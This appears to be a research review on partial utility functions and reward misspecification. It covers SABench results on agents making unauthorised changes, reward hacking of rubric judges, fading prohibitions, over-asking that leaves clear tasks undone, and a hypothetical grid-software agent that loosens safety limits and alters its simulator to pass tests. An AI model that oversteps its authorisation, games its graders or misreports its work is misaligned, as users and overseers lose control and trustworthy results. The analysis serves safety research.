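*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a middle position. It grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but argues that today's systems learn such concepts very early in their development, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivations. By contrast, natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, could not point human motivations directly at genetic fitness.

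How much this dispute matters for a partial utility depends on how engineers use the language model. If they build a separate agent to maximise the model's ratings, the model itself doesn't need to care about anything. But its ratings then become a proxy, and the agent will look for outcomes that the model rates too highly.

For illustration, suppose the model weighs all four features of the feed correctly but judges well-being partly by how friendly the comments look. The agent can plant friendly comments. Each unit of planted friendliness, F, raises the model's estimate of well-being by one, and planting it takes up screen space, so the budget becomes

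A² + B² + C² + D² + F²/4 ≤ 100

An agent that maximises the model's score, A + B + C + D + F, ends with each of the real features at 3.54 and F at 14.14. The model scores this feed at 28.28, but the designer's true utility is 14.14, the same as if the agent had ignored diversity and well-being. A person reading the feed might make the same mistake as the model, so a model that matches ordinary people's judgments can still be a poor target for a strong optimiser.

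The other possibility is that the language model is itself the agent and fills the gaps in its instructions as it works. Its behaviour then depends on whether it applies what it has learned. Researchers can test this, at least for current models and tasks.

### Written guidance on unstated wishes

AI developers already rely on this kind of judgement. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that a user hasn't stated and might not think to mention. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. In a similar document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well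 as its wording.

The bug example has two gaps. Claude should infer that the user would want to know about the other bugs, but it shouldn't infer permission to rewrite code the user never mentioned. An agent that is good at guessing what people want may be especially likely to do more than they asked.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, to measure how often this happens. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Newer models have since replaced several of these models.

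Every task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. A program extracts each change that the agent successfully made, such as sending an email or cancelling a meeting, and calculates

unauthorised changes = changes made − (changes authorised + routine bookkeeping)

The bookkeeping allowance covers only marking an email as read after the agent has dealt with it. The program also replays the agent's changes on a copy of the original data to check whether the agent met the user's goal. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions or on another language model's opinion.

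In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout. The ticket system contains an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models answered the client and also added a comment to the ticket, which nobody had asked them to touch. An ordinary test would still have given them full marks because they met the goal.

The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs of 45 tasks in which the user's request is ambiguous and the agent is supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to meet, so the program automatically counts every run of them as meeting the goal. When the task was clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate for all runs on clear tasks was higher, at 8.4%, because agents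 that failed at a task often changed the wrong thing.

The models differed much more in restraint than in competence. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Each task contains one of four traps. For some traps, the agent already had an instruction that should have prevented the failure, so not every failure here comes from an unfilled gap.

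| Trap | Example | Runs with unauthorised changes | Had anyone stated the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email", when two emails match | 38.8% | Yes, all agents had instructions to ask |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request, when a similar email is in the inbox | 7.8% | Yes, the request identifies the email |
| Knock-on effects | Move a meeting, without sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% | No |
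| Overreach | Answer a customer, without commenting on a linked ticket | 11.0% | No |

The percentages imply that 192 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes were on ambiguous tasks. Every agent's instructions included a sentence telling it to ask a short question instead of guessing. Some agents may have ignored this, while others may not have noticed the ambiguity. Failure to notice seems likely to explain much of the guessing, because agents guessed in only 10.6% of ambiguous runs when the item they had to find stood alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to a recurring series, an email thread or a group of related tickets.

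About 100 of the 337 runs were on the two kinds of task where nobody had stated the limit. These are the benchmark's best evidence about incomplete specification. They amount to just under 9% of the runs on such tasks, so the agents usually respected a limit that they had to work out for themselves. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on what the extra changes do. The benchmark records that people outside the organisation could see a change in half of the 337 runs, but it doesn't measure harm.

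People don't always agree about these limits either. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They had no clear majority on the other 28, so there may be no shared norm for an agent to learn in those cases. If the benchmark counts only changes that outsiders can see, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%, but the large differences between models remain.

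### Whether agents ask

When common sense doesn't settle what someone wants, an agent can ask, as the robots that query their teachers do. In the 495 ambiguous runs, the agents asked a relevant question 56.8% of the time, made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, and did neither 4.4% of the time. Three people who tried a sample of the tasks mostly chose to ask when the request was ambiguous, but the group was too small for a precise benchmark.

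Agents can also ask too many questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes, but it asked a question and left the work undone in 17.3% of the clear tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this in only 2.6% of clear tasks and completed more of them than any other model, but it made more than twice as many unauthorised changes as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports an attempt to make three of the models more careful. New instructions required them to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The test used all 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 of the harder clear ones. Because ambiguous tasks always count as successes, the whole increase in unfinished work came from the 70 clear tasks, and the last two columns below give the results for those alone.

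| Model | Unauthorised changes, usual instructions | With the new rule | Clear tasks completed, usual instructions | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 93% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 90% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 96% | 74% |

The rule prevented between half and three-quarters of the unauthorised changes, so these models still benefited from an explicit limit. It also stopped them from finishing many tasks where the user had been clear. The table probably overstates this problem, because the test ended when the agent asked its question. In an office, the user could say yes and the agent could carry on. A milder rule, which made agents list their intended changes before making them, left fewer tasks unfinished but clearly reduced unauthorised changes only for Qwen.

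Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask might also reveal how well its aims match its user's. An agent whose aims differ from the user's loses more when she replaces its choice with her own, so it has more reason to avoid asking. They warn that a strategic agent could exploit a simple count of questions by asking only when it has little to lose, so the test would have to consider which actions the agent asked about.

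### Prohibitions that fade

A designer who doesn't trust an agent's common sense can state limits explicitly, but agents sometimes lose track of stated limits during long tasks. Gamage (2026) tested this in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, using 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a faulty web application. Early on, each agent read a policy file with eight rules. Three required the agent to include something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against the rules.

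Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although nobody had withdrawn the rule against them or tried to trick the model. It included the incident number every time, so a company that checked only for that number would have missed the problem.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for only four of the models. Three of them had trouble avoiding bullet points, but the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule. The models kept to other prohibitions much longer, and Mistral was still avoiding "however" at turn 25. Models also missed some requirements. Qwen 3.5 reliably included the incident number but left out a required closing phrase in more than half of its reports.

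Gamage's explanation is that the policy file competes for the model's attention with everything after it. Most of the models failed more often when the agent also received descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added roughly 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Requirements may also last because following them gives the agent examples to copy. An agent that has written the incident number ten times has ten examples, but leaving out bullet points produces none. The experiment couldn't separate the two explanations. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions about every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral.

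In these failures, the designer had stated the rule and the agent had read it, so the specification wasn't incomplete. The failures still affect how much a designer can leave to common sense. No shared norm forbids bullet points in a fault report, and a model's habits favour them, so an agent can learn only from its instructions that the designer doesn't want them. Many of a real employer's limits are similar, such as which colleagues may see a draft. Other limits reflect widely shared norms, and an agent might keep to "never reveal a customer's password" even after losing track of the file that contained the rule. Gamage tested only formatting rules and proposes testing prohibitions on leaking secrets next.

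## Does training on listed features damage the unlisted ones?

An agent that is indifferent to unlisted features should sacrifice them whenever that raises its score, but an agent that has learned common sense might leave them intact. Developers now train language models on written lists of features, so researchers can check which of these happens.

### How a rubric trains a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is

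score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

The model in training writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check answers the way it can check arithmetic.

A rubric is a partial utility function over features of text. Its criteria cover some features and leave out whatever else a reader would care about. Training on a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments to separate these two failures.

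They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and was not used in training. On a sample of answers, the strong judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge's matched on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

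### When the judge misapplies the rubric

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score for the same answers on the same rubrics levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge just as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

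The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer merely implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%.

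*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effect over longer training. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's training answers, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then, every science answer ran until it hit the length limit.

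This is overoptimisation, but it mostly damages the stated features. The stronger judge also scores answers against a rubric, so the decline in its scores shows that the model was meeting fewer of the criteria than the training judge's scores indicated. A better judge prevents much of this.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and the original, untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

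| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not all the ways it could be misleading or padded.

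Average answer length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to a question met more of the criteria that reward content, they made more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The loss of accuracy may therefore come mainly from making more claims, though these results are correlations and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

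The size of the reversal depends on what the judges valued. For the comparison without rubrics, they were told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Someone who wanted an exhaustive answer might have chosen differently. No doctors compared these answers, although in a separate check the panel's decisions on individual criteria agreed reasonably well with those of medical experts.

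The damage was also much smaller on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The kind of question probably matters too. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them.

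A stronger judge reduces the harm without removing it. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Listed but outweighed

A feature can get worse even when the rubric mentions it. Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Two of its 16 criteria ask for a brief, focused answer. Others ask for a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used twice. A model can get most of the score by ignoring the request for brevity.

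Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, measured this effect while training Qwen3-4B on chat questions. They sorted the criteria into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but the communication style score stagnated, and scores on the conciseness criteria within that group fell steadily. When they statistically removed the overlap between groups, the part of the score unique to factual reliability also declined. The groups whose scores rose carried much more weight than those that stagnated or fell.

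Giving a feature too little weight can therefore have nearly the same effect as omitting it. In the feed example, an agent that gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight finished with both close to zero.

Overoptimisation reversed part of the chat model's improvement, but the model was still better late in training than before it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares whole answers, it scored 61.8 before training, 70.8 at its best, and 67.4 on average late in training.

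### Missing the one thing that matters

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more serious loss in Qwen3-4B after training on medical rubrics. Coverage measures how many of HealthBench's question-specific criteria an answer meets. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, using separate criteria agreed by physicians. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

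When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The researchers blame adding up the criteria more than omissions. When scores are added, an answer can make up for missing the crucial advice by including enough minor points. In tests on answers from the untrained model, naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

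A utility function can include every feature and still be incomplete, because it can combine them in the wrong way. If failing to send a sick baby to hospital ruins an answer whatever else it contains, the true utility is closer to a product of the features than a sum. A designer who adds up the feature scores can then get the trade-offs badly wrong.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. They score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. Dropping half the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Its peak scores changed little. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few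 criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with probability one-half removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

Most of these results come from single training runs, and repeat runs can differ a lot. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary dropout twice in only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Dropout also improved late scores on all four of Xia and colleagues' benchmarks, which is some independent support.

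Dropout makes the stated features harder to exploit, but it cannot protect a feature that appears in no criterion. It may still reduce padding indirectly if the padding served only to satisfy a few predictable criteria.

### Changing how criteria combine

Xia and colleagues keep every criterion but give each group equal influence. For each group, they measure how many standard deviations an answer scores above or below the average of the model's other answers to the same question, then average these figures across groups. The late Arena-Hard score rose to 72.5, compared with 69.5 when half the criteria were dropped, and answers became somewhat shorter. Averaging the groups' raw scores did worse than ordinary rubric training, because the groups whose scores varied most dominated the result.

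*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* requires groups of criteria to hold jointly:

group score = 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group, otherwise 0

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives 4 points for telling the parent to call a doctor immediately and 2 points each for listing warning signs, explaining how to take a temperature and recommending fluids. An answer that does everything except tell the parent to call scores 6 out of 10. Now suppose the first two criteria form one group, the other two form another, and a group earns points only if all its criteria are met. The same answer scores 4. Adding the advice to call gains 6 points instead of 4, and an answer that only recommends fluids scores nothing.

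The full method also rewrites each group as a short description, ending with a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the criteria without rewording them still raised appropriateness to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked about as well as the full method. Shortening the average answer by 42% hardly helped, so the harm didn't come from length alone.

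These results support the researchers' claim that the sum is partly to blame, and suggest that omission is not the whole explanation. But grouping recovered less than two-fifths of the loss, and 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers also had to add a failure condition because no criterion forbade an unnecessary, high-risk medical test. The model trained with the full method wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material could still earn credit in another group.

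### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon revise criteria in response to what the model being trained writes. After each stage of training, a separate language model call proposes clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a change only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and preserves the original requirement. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the trained model keeps failing, and credits only content that the answer contains and supports.

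Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions before training, 10.6 after training with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 with the full method, which revises the rubric during training. A different training algorithm without these revisions did slightly better, at 13.3. Restarting training with the final rubric gave only 9.0, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from revising the rubric as the model changes. Each result comes from a single run.

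Every revision must preserve the original requirements, so this process can't add a feature that the designer forgot. Fan and Yoon handle some omissions separately, by reducing the reward for any answer that is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. They kept this penalty in every version of the method they compared, so the comparisons don't show how much it contributed.

Another approach is to add a signal that isn't broken down into criteria. Xia and colleagues took a preference model, which is trained to predict which of two answers is better overall, removed the part of its score that the rubric already explained, and combined the rest with the rubric. Late in training, the Arena-Hard score reached 79.6, compared with 77.1 for the preference model alone. However, the benchmark measures overall preference, which favours this approach, and a preference model is another proxy that training can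 exploit.

The results below come from different models and measures, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | What the score measures | Before training | Ordinary rubric training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop half the criteria | Chat, whole answers compared | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| Equal say for each group | Chat, whole answers compared | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
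| Groups must hold jointly | Medicine, physicians' criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Revise during training | Medicine, accuracy | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.0 |

### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Social networks have used partial utilities on real people for years. Twitter's ranking algorithm, for example, selected posts largely by how likely a user was to engage with them, such as by replying or clicking "like". Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected posts from the personalised timelines of roughly 800 users, and the posts each user would have seen in chronological order. The users answered questions about a sample of posts from both timelines.

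Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological timeline. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. But across all topics, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection.

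Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but risked showing people more posts from their own side, so correcting for one neglected feature may have harmed another.

The audit covers volunteers on one platform at one time, and it measures immediate reactions rather than lasting effects on well-being. Chronological order is only one possible baseline. Still, the audit found differences of eight to ten percentage points in a system in real use, along with a small overall gain in satisfaction.

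### How well the resource model fits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, features compete for a limited budget, and an agent that fully optimises the stated features drives every unstated one to its lowest possible value. Rubric training matches some of these assumptions better than others.

Completeness conflicts with conciseness because each added fact makes an answer longer. It seems to reduce accuracy less directly, because answers with more claims contain more errors. But shorter answers didn't restore appropriateness, which suggests that limited space doesn't explain all of the damage.

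Some unlisted qualities improve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared appropriateness across four subjects, using criteria outside the training rubrics. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek prefers untrained model | GPT prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
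| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed. In writing, listed and unlisted qualities improved together, though the researchers don't know why. The model's assumption that an agent can gain on stated features by giving up unstated ones doesn't seem to hold there. In science, the judges disagree about whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

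Training also stops well short of complete optimisation. After Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training, conciseness still scored 2.80 on a scale with a minimum of 1, and safety had barely changed. The theorem describes the state an agent reaches if nothing stops it from optimising, but these experiments show only part of the change leading to that state.

The timing of the damage varies. Yang and colleagues' medical scores rose for about 240 steps before they fell, much as true utility first rises in the feed example. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of a repeated medical run, so a developer who waited for the overall score to drop would have noticed too late. In the feed, diversity and well-being hold steady until the spare budget runs out, so the immediate fall suggests that this model could gain little before it began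 to sacrifice appropriateness.

The medical results also count against the view that common sense will fill the gaps. The untrained model gave appropriate advice about twice as often as the trained one, although nobody had given it the physicians' criteria. It had already learned something about which advice matters most, and training on the rubric made it act on this less. The models in these experiments had between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the tests of omitted features used only the smaller ones, so much larger models might retain more of what they had learned.

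## Is the loss from a partly right utility modest or catastrophic?

After rubric training, a medical model wrote long answers with more false claims, a real but not catastrophic loss. But under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2, losses can be unlimited. To judge which kind of loss is more likely, researchers first have to decide what to compare an agent's results with.

The loss is usually measured against the best possible outcome, so a proof that an agent does worse than optimal doesn't show that it does harm. For the feed, the best possible U is 20, and the designer would have had 16 without any agent. An agent that holds diversity and well-being fixed brings U to 19.48, which helps her, while one that ignores them brings it to 14.14, which harms her.

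### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an agent could ever improve by the proxy's standard while getting worse by the true one. Let J(π) be the average total reward that an agent earns by following policy π, a rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

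J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

The feed example fits this description because the agent's final feed has a higher stated utility than the starting feed (14.14 against 4) but a lower true utility (14.14 against 16).

A proxy that leaves out a feature isn't always hackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to the owner, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the reward counts.

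This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen, and another tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads. The two-room reward gives the coin-tosser 0.5 and the kitchen cleaner 0, but the owner values the coin-tosser's work at 0.5 and the kitchen cleaner's at 1. Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some unhackable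 proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

The theorem covers nearly every proxy a designer might write, but it does not measure harm. The coin-tossing robot's owner loses half a clean room, and the definition would treat the loss of a city the same way. The definition also counts reversals an agent is unlikely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way, even if its owner would prefer that. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

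### A threshold for catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points. The first is the baseline value, which is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent, including any improvements people would make themselves. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but the harm could be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the scale needs a second point to show how bad the harm is.

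Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value as their benchmark for catastrophe. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the course of events is a random sequence of states that is independent of her true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The worst possible outcome would be a poor benchmark because a malicious agent would aim for it, and people who worry about misspecified objectives mostly expect indifference instead. Cutting down a rainforest, for example, is terrible for the animals but not as bad as deliberately torturing them.

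An agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is the higher of the two. It also leaves the choice of η open.

In their gridworld, the designer wants to be near one square and far from another, and she has already moved most of the way to the good one. Staying where she is would be worth about 4.1, and the progress she would make without an agent adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The good and bad squares could be anywhere, so a path chosen without regard to them is worth 0 on average. With η at 0.5, the threshold is 3.9. An agent that froze everything in its present state would prevent her further progress and score 4.1, just above the threshold.

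A bad path through a grid doesn't look like a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also describe a city that a player has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of a billion blocks. A very short program can fill the grid with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Either way the city is gone, although a city of giant spiders built to terrify a designer who fears them would be worse. Describing a city she would like takes a much longer program. This argument is informal, and someone could invent a programming language in which her favourite city had the shortest description, but ordinary languages are not like that.

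For the feed, suppose the orthogonal case is an empty feed with a U of 0, and that without an agent the feed would stay at 16.

| Agent | Final U | How far it falls from baseline towards orthogonal value |
|---|---|---|
| Holds diversity and well-being fixed | 19.48 | Not at all |
| Ignores them, floors at 0 | 14.14 | 12% |
| Ignores them, floors at −14 | −12 | 175% |

The second and third agents have the same partial utility, but only the third does catastrophic harm at η = 0.5. The definition lets us classify these results once they are worked out, but not predict which partial utilities will lead to catastrophe.

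### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem on how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain to keep an agent above a safety threshold. They assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward the designer fixed in advance. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

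Their threshold in this earlier paper lies between two reference points. The upper one is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about the world or the designer, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower one is roughly how well the designer fares when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to hers. They later abandoned the lower point because it depends on what such an agent would do, which is part of the dispute.

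The theorem states that

information needed, in bits ≥ K / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. K grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. If T is the threshold and e is a number slightly above the lower reference point, then

K = T × log2(T/e) + (1 − T) × log2((1 − T)/(1 − e))

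The division by p is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Her reward has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be available.

Suppose T is 0.5 and e is 2^−100, so K is 49 bits. If no single outcome is attainable with an average chance above one in a million, the reward must contain at least 49 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand but small for a modern training dataset. More extreme numbers make the requirement prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete outcome for a company's coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. This estimate is a judgement about the real world, not part of the proof.

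Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It earns reward for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but she would still have to foresee every other harmful way to earn the reward.

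The most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that the designer likes one feed would then reveal nothing about whether she likes another feed with slightly more revenue. In a utility built from features, these values are linked, because a single weight on well-being helps to rank every feed. If the designer's true utility is a weighted sum of four known features, four weights specify it, however many feeds there are.

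Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups, with equal value inside each group and independent values between groups. They argue that this would still require a lot of information, because a group may be no easier to attain than any one of its members. For this argument, they assume that actions have predictable results and that either all or none of the outcomes in a group are attainable. The argument also doesn't cover a simple sum of features, where knowing the value of some groups would help to predict the value of others.

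The paper's third theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, an agent can do better than an uninformed one by optimising some reward within that limit at some sufficiently weak level. This requires that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem proves only that a suitable reward and level exist, so a designer who has already written her reward can't use the theorem to find out when to stop optimising it.

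### Listing the right features for the wrong reasons

A utility function that includes every relevant feature can still lead to catastrophe if it gets the trade-offs wrong, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Suppose there are two features and the agent can reach any point in a diamond with corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). The designer values the second feature three times as much as the first, so her best outcome is (0, 10), worth 30. The agent's utility function reverses the weights, so it chooses (10, 0), which is worth 10 to her, the lowest value in the diamond. Cross and colleagues call a proxy utility function catastrophic if it leads to the lowest value available. That value may still be tolerable, and they prove only that such proxies exist, not that designers are likely to write them.

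A designer can also include a feature in the utility function because it usually leads to something she wants, and the agent may then pursue that feature for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 for each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

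Let M be 100 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1%. Suppose the designer's proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps heading for the terminal goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

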